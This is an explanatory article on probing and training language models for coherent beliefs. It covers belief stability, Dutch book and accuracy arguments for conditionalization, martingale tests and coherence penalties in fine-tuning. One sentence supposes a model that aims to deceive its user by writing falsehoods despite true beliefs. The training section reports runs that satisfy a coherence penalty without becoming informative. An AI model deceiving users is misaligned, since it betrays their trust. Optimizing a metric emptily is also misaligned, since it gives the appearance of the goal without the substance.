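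Suppose a model supports two claims equally, "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway". If it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris, because it has not ruled out an incompatible claim. In the experiments, average stability was typically 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. The reading for a belief on its own explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

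Low stability is not always a fault, since learning that x is true is sometimes a good reason to give up P. But the measure can also count a belief as lost when x is irrelevant to it. Suppose P has a 0.80 probability of being true, and x is an unrelated statement with a 0.10 probability of being false. A coherent agent then gives "given x, P" a 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 probability of being true, so with a threshold of 0.75 the belief counts as lost. Dividing by 0.9 would give the ordinary conditional probability, which is still 0.80. Dies and colleagues deliberately left out this step so that a shift from "true" to "neither" would count against a belief. When they used a second method that includes the division, most stability scores rose toward 1, but the two methods ranked beliefs similarly, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the scores.

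Dies and colleagues tested whether stability predicts behavior by pairing beliefs that had similar readings but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced." In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for its first answer changed more, on average, for the less stable beliefs. The differences were small, and the researchers could confidently rule out a difference of zero in only 11 combinations. Still, the relations among the probes' readings helped somewhat to predict how the models would behave, beyond what each reading predicted alone.

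### Evidence that the model uses the representation

A probe with coherent readings might still be tracking what is true in a story, or what a character believes, rather than what the model believes. Testing more sentences for coherence cannot settle this, because a probability function passes every such test, whatever it represents. Incoherent readings are evidence against a candidate representation of belief, unless a better probe of the same activations removes the incoherence.

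Accuracy helps rule out the story and the character where they differ from the facts. For claims whose truth we don't know, we need to test how the model uses the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that must choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to take out in the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. An experimenter then alters the activations so that the supposed representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" changes from true to false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation as a belief.

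The changes in behavior that Mendozza and Søgaard produced are evidence of this kind. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) tests a more specific behavior, whether a model takes back a wrong answer. Models did so only when their activations while writing indicated that the answer was incorrect. This internal signal often differed from the answers the same models gave when asked about the fact directly. Altering the activations to indicate that an answer was wrong made the models more likely to check it and take it back.

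These experiments treat belief as a matter of true or false. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studies degrees of belief in an artificial setting where the correct probabilities are known. A process that moves between hidden states generates a sequence of symbols, and an ideal observer uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each state. Linear probes with enough capacity recovered those probabilities almost perfectly from a language model's residual stream. The researchers also transplanted activations from one sequence into another to see which representations affected the model's predictions. When good prediction required combining many noisy observations, the model seemed to rely on a richer representation than a record of which symbol tends to follow which. In this setting a probe's target is a credence rather than a truth value, which removes the worry about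 hidden overconfidence. But a probability for the hidden state of an artificial process is very different from a credence about tomorrow's weather.

Evidence that a model uses a representation can also mislead. Pushing the activations far enough along any of many directions will change what the model writes, so the change is evidence of belief only if it is the one that a change of belief would produce. A representation of Alice's opinion would also affect the output if the question were what Alice thinks. The model's goals matter too, because a model with the goal of deceiving its user would act on a true belief by writing something false.

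An experimenter could combine the two kinds of evidence by altering one representation and checking the effect on others. If a model has a single belief about whether it will rain tomorrow, strengthening its representation of "it will rain" should lower the probe's reading for "it will not rain" and make the model more likely to recommend an umbrella. If the reading for "it will rain" rises from 0.6 to 0.9 but the reading for "it will not rain" stays at 0.5, the probe has probably found a separate response to each sentence.

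## How models revise probabilities, and training for coherence

People usually change what a model believes by giving it evidence rather than by artificially altering its activations. The probability axioms don't determine how the model should respond to that evidence. For example, an agent could have credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain at breakfast, learn nothing all morning, and have credences of 0.1 and 0.9 at lunch. Its credences are coherent at both times. Conditionalization, the rule that new credences should equal the old ones conditional on what the agent has learned, forbids this change, but the rule needs its own justification.

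### A Dutch book over time

David Lewis devised the standard betting argument for conditionalization, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. William Talbott's encyclopedia supplement on Dutch books gives a numerical example that we can apply to the weather.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.2 that the barometer will fall tonight, 0.2 that it will rain tomorrow, and 0.1 that both will happen. Its credence in rain given a fall is therefore 0.5. But it plans to adopt a credence of 0.6 in rain if it sees the barometer fall. A bookie who knows this arranges two bets now and a third if the barometer falls:

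- The agent pays 2 cents for a ticket that pays 10 cents if the barometer falls.
- The agent sells a $1 bet on rain for 50 cents. The bet is off if the barometer doesn't fall.
- If the barometer falls, the agent buys a $1 ticket on rain for 60 cents.

| Outcome | First bet | Second bet | Third bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fall | −0.02 | 0 | none | −0.02 |
| Fall, then rain | +0.08 | −0.50 | +0.40 | −0.02 |
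| Fall, no rain | +0.08 | +0.50 | −0.60 | −0.02 |

If the barometer falls, the agent has sold a bet on rain for 50 cents and bought it back for 60. The first bet spreads this 10-cent loss so that the agent loses the same amount whether or not the barometer falls. In general, the sure loss is the credence in the evidence times the gap between the planned credence and the conditional one, which here is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 cents. If the planned credence is too low, the bookie keeps the first bet and reverses the other two.

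The bookie has to know the plan in advance. An agent that has no plan and changes its mind may lose money, but nobody can arrange the first two bets to guarantee a loss. The argument is therefore an objection to a combination of present credences and a plan for revising them.

Similar Dutch book arguments seem to support implausible conclusions too. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle requires your current credence in A, supposing that you will later have credence r in A, to be r. Suppose you expect that after several drinks you will be 99% sure you can drive home safely. Reflection would require you to be 99% sure now, which is absurd. In an abstract listed in PhilArchive's *References in Dutch book arguments*, Anna Mahtani notes that a Dutch book over time supports Reflection, and asks whether we should reject all such arguments. Rachael Briggs proposed a test meant to keep the argument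 for conditionalization and discard the one for Reflection. The two cases do seem different, because the drinker expects to lose judgment rather than respond to evidence. If so, a sure loss over time isn't enough to show that an agent's present credences are irrational.

### Expected accuracy

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, argue from accuracy instead. They prove that, under certain conditions on the measure of accuracy, conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximizes expected accuracy.

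The agent in the barometer example can calculate this from its own credences. Its credence in rain given a falling barometer is 0.5, so if the barometer falls, the expected squared error of a credence x in rain is 0.5 × (1 − x)² + 0.5 × x². This is 0.25 for x = 0.5 and 0.26 for the planned 0.6, so the agent expects to be more accurate if it plans to adopt 0.5 instead.

The general proof is similar. Let the agent plan to have credence x_E in A if it learns E. With a scoring rule s, the plan's expected penalty is the sum, over everything the agent might learn, of

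P(E) × [P(A | E) × s(1, x_E) + (1 − P(A | E)) × s(0, x_E)].

If s is strictly proper, each bracket is lowest when x_E = P(A | E), so the best plan is to conditionalize.

This assumes that the agent will learn exactly one of several incompatible propositions. Suppose a friend mentions wind only on days when it is also raining. If she tells you it is windy, conditionalizing on "it is windy" would leave you unsure about rain, though you should be certain of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miriam Schoenfield showed that in such cases the most accurate plan is to conditionalize on the fact that you received the evidence. When a user tells a language model something, the evidence is therefore that the user said it, which may support more or less than the statement itself.

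Greaves and Wallace's argument is also about plans, so it doesn't rule out planning to conditionalize and then adopting some other credence. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew address the choice an agent makes after it gets the evidence. In their argument, the agent uses its old credences to calculate expected accuracy, counting only the cases its evidence leaves open, and picks the new credences that score best. This again gives conditionalization. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018), by Briggs and Pettigrew, instead scores the accuracy of the agent's initial credences and its plan together. If the plan isn't to conditionalize, some other pair of initial credences and plan has a better total score in every case.

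### The martingale property

An agent that plans to conditionalize cannot expect its credence to move in a particular direction. By the law of total probability, the average of its possible future credences in A, weighted by how likely it is to adopt each, is

Σ P(E) × P(A | E) = P(A).

Under the *martingale property*, an agent's expected future credence equals its present one. In the barometer example, the credence in rain should become 0.5 after a fall and 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 otherwise. The expected credence is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.2, the same as the present credence. If the agent instead plans to adopt 0.6 after a fall, the expected credence is 0.22. The excess of 0.02 equals the bookie's guaranteed profit, in dollars, on a $1 bet.

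Checking the property for one proposition is a weak test. An agent that ignores all evidence passes, and so does one that overreacts in both directions, moving to 0.6 after a fall and 0.1 otherwise. The test is stricter if it also covers combinations of the claim and the evidence, such as "fall and rain". The overreacting agent's current credence in that combination is 0.1, but its expected future credence is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so it fails.

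### Do models update by Bayes' theorem?

A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so its probabilities change only as text is added. The weights already determine how those probabilities will respond to any evidence, which makes arguments about plans for revising probabilities unusually relevant. Someone with a copy of the model can find out how it will respond before the evidence arrives, and so can learn everything the bookie in Lewis's argument needs to know.

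Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models that had trained only to predict text. In one example, the model completes "My favourite author is" with William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, with or without an earlier remark about liking social observers. For two options c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' theorem implies

log[P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log[P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log[P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)].

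The left side is the update the model makes, and the right side is the update it should make, given the probability it assigns to the remark after each author's name. The *Bayesian coherence coefficient* is the correlation between the two sides, here over 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and earlier conversation. The table also gives the slope of the left side against the right, which should be 1.

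| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Across all models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. It also rose significantly with scores on four of six capability benchmarks.

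A high coefficient doesn't mean that updates are the right size. A model that always moved exactly half as far as it should in log-odds would have a perfect coefficient of 1. In fact, every model moved too little. Suppose a model gives Austen a probability of 0.25 against Shakespeare, and the remark is four times as probable after Austen's name. The probability should rise to 0.57, but with the largest Qwen model's slope it would rise only to 0.39. (Noise in the measured probabilities could also flatten the slope.)

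These are token probabilities, and the two sides of the equation come from different texts, one that names the author first and one that starts with the remark. A model can predict both texts perfectly and still fail the test if people write them with different frequencies. The failures violate Bayes' theorem only if we treat token probabilities as credences in what the sentences mean.

Newer models that reason before answering do much better on problems with a known solution. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed models a list of cases, each with up to five yes/no features and an outcome, and asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case. They separately asked for decisions with stated costs. With at most one feature, GPT-5.5 (medium reasoning), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (both high reasoning)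 made every decision correctly. With five features, Gemini's and Claude's losses came mainly from wrong probabilities. Some of these probabilities may reflect a different reading of the data, because the models had to guess that only the number of features present mattered.

### Answering the same question repeatedly

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the martingale property without giving the model any evidence. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a multiple-choice question and told it to keep answering, one letter per line. Before each answer, they computed the model's probability for every option. Under the martingale property, if the model gives option A a probability of 0.6 for its first answer, then the probability of A for its tenth answer, averaged over many runs, should also be 0.6.

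The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five answers from separate conversations into the prompt removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model gets information about its own uncertainty from its earlier answers, and that it needs several of them before its probabilities become stable.

Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient, and even a process that has the property may carry no information about the question. One example is an urn that starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. We draw a ball, write down its letter, and return it with another ball of the same letter. The probability of A starts at ½ and becomes ⅔ or ⅓ with equal chances, so its expected value stays at ½. At every later step, the expected next probability likewise equals the current one. A model that copied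 its earlier answers in this way would pass a test for the martingale property.

The probabilities a model settles on can also be worse than its first ones. On commonsense questions, Llama's preferred answer was right 78% of the time when the researchers asked it directly, but 50% of the time in long sequences with no answers supplied.

Kim and colleagues then trained models to reduce the drift. Let p_k be the model's probabilities for its kth next answer, averaged over simulated runs. For an earlier step j and a later step k, their *self-consistency loss* is

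−Σ p_k(a) × log p_j(a), summed over the possible answers a.

Training holds the later probabilities fixed and moves the earlier ones toward them, using a loss that does not depend on the correct answer. This training substantially reduced drift in both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

When the prompt included five answers from separate conversations, the trained Llama model was about as accurate as the original model asked directly, and it was better calibrated on all three benchmarks. On the commonsense questions, for example, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.11 to 0.07. With only one such answer, the trained model was worse calibrated than the original on two of the three benchmarks.

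### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

We can also train models to respond better to evidence. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) distinguishes this from the training itself being Bayesian. A trained network may closely approximate Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but it doesn't follow that training conditionalizes a probability distribution over the network's weights.

In an early demonstration in 2023, Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson found that language models trained on synthetic data became more coherent through further training on their own outputs, as Andrews reports.

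Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a Bayesian program as the teacher. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which flight the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and the assistant must infer which of 624 possible sets of preferences the user has. The Bayesian program initially assigns equal probability to each set and conditionalizes after every round.

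The program's accuracy rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, barely above guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 45% to 51%, and people improved from 39% to 47%.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of each of three small models. They trained one version to imitate the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes, and the other to give the user's true choice every time. After five rounds, the Gemma model trained to imitate the program was right 76% of the time, compared with 61% for the one trained on true choices. The models trained to imitate the program also improved at recommending hotels and shopping for real products, which they had not been trained to do.

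Training on the program's guesses works better than training on correct answers because the guesses always follow from what the assistant has seen. In the first rounds, nobody could infer the user's choice from the evidence, so a model trained to give that choice is partly learning from noise.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the Gemma models' activations to find out whether the imitator had learned to update beliefs or only to choose flights. Probes recovered probabilities for the user's preferences from both fine-tuned models, and the imitator's were closer to the Bayesian program's. The imitator recommended the same flight as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices. When it disagreed, it usually recommended the program's second choice.

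Transferring the imitator's internal beliefs into the other model made that model's recommendations more Bayesian, but still less Bayesian than the imitator's. So the imitator had acquired both better beliefs and a better way of using them.

Sun and colleagues found that models rewarded only for accurate probabilities gave more accurate ones but didn't necessarily make better decisions. Rewarding only good decisions improved decisions without a corresponding improvement in probabilities. Rewarding both improved both, but the gains depended on asking questions in the same format as in training.

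### Penalizing incoherence directly

Training on text alone can leave a model incoherent even if it predicts the text perfectly. Dragonevskiy proves this with two groups of writers, equally common in the training data, who disagree about a claim. Suppose 55% of those who assert the claim write formally, compared with 45% of those who deny it. A perfect predictor would give the claim a probability of 0.55 when asked formally, and its negation 0.55 when asked informally. Like the rain agent's credences, these sum to 1.1. More data won't help, because both numbers are correct predictions of what such writers write.

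One remedy is to reward forecasts according to what happens. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues did this in 2025 and reduced violations on Paleka and colleagues' consistency tests, although the reward did not measure consistency. This makes sense because a forecaster that knew the correct probability of every event would also be coherent.

Other proposals target coherence itself. In 2025, Lee and colleagues proposed giving forecasters an additional reward for consistency. Andrews proposes adding the largest sure loss to the quantity that training minimizes. Andrews's method doesn't require correct answers, but as of August 2026 it had not been tested in a training experiment.

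Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B against a narrower set of Dutch books. The opponent could bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two question formats, and the model was penalized by the amount of the opponent's guaranteed profit. The model also trained on yes/no questions about facts. Before training, its median sure loss on a statement and its negation was 0.237 per dollar staked, compared with the rain agent's 0.05. Training on the factual questions alone raised the loss to 0.331, while training on them with the penalty lowered it to 0.003.

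But in two of the four runs, the model became coherent without becoming informative. It could do this by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. The penalty allows both because it is zero for every coherent set of credences. If the rain agent moves to 0.02 for rain and 0.98 for no rain, no bookie can exploit it, but if it rains, its Brier score worsens from 0.41 to 1.92. Moving to the nearest coherent credences would improve its score whether or not it rains, but the penalty doesn't make training stop there.

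Dragonevskiy solved this by adding a Brier penalty on statements with known truth values. Over ten runs, the median sure loss on negations averaged 0.0015. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, slightly above the 83.2% for models trained on facts alone. The Brier penalty alone reduced incoherence on negations but not between question formats, so the betting penalty was still needed.

The combination was less reliable in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. Incoherence on negations fell to almost zero, but one of the four runs ended with 51% accuracy on yes/no facts, about the same as guessing. Dragonevskiy also found that the 7B model was close to certain about almost everything even before this training, which makes many coherence tests easy to pass.
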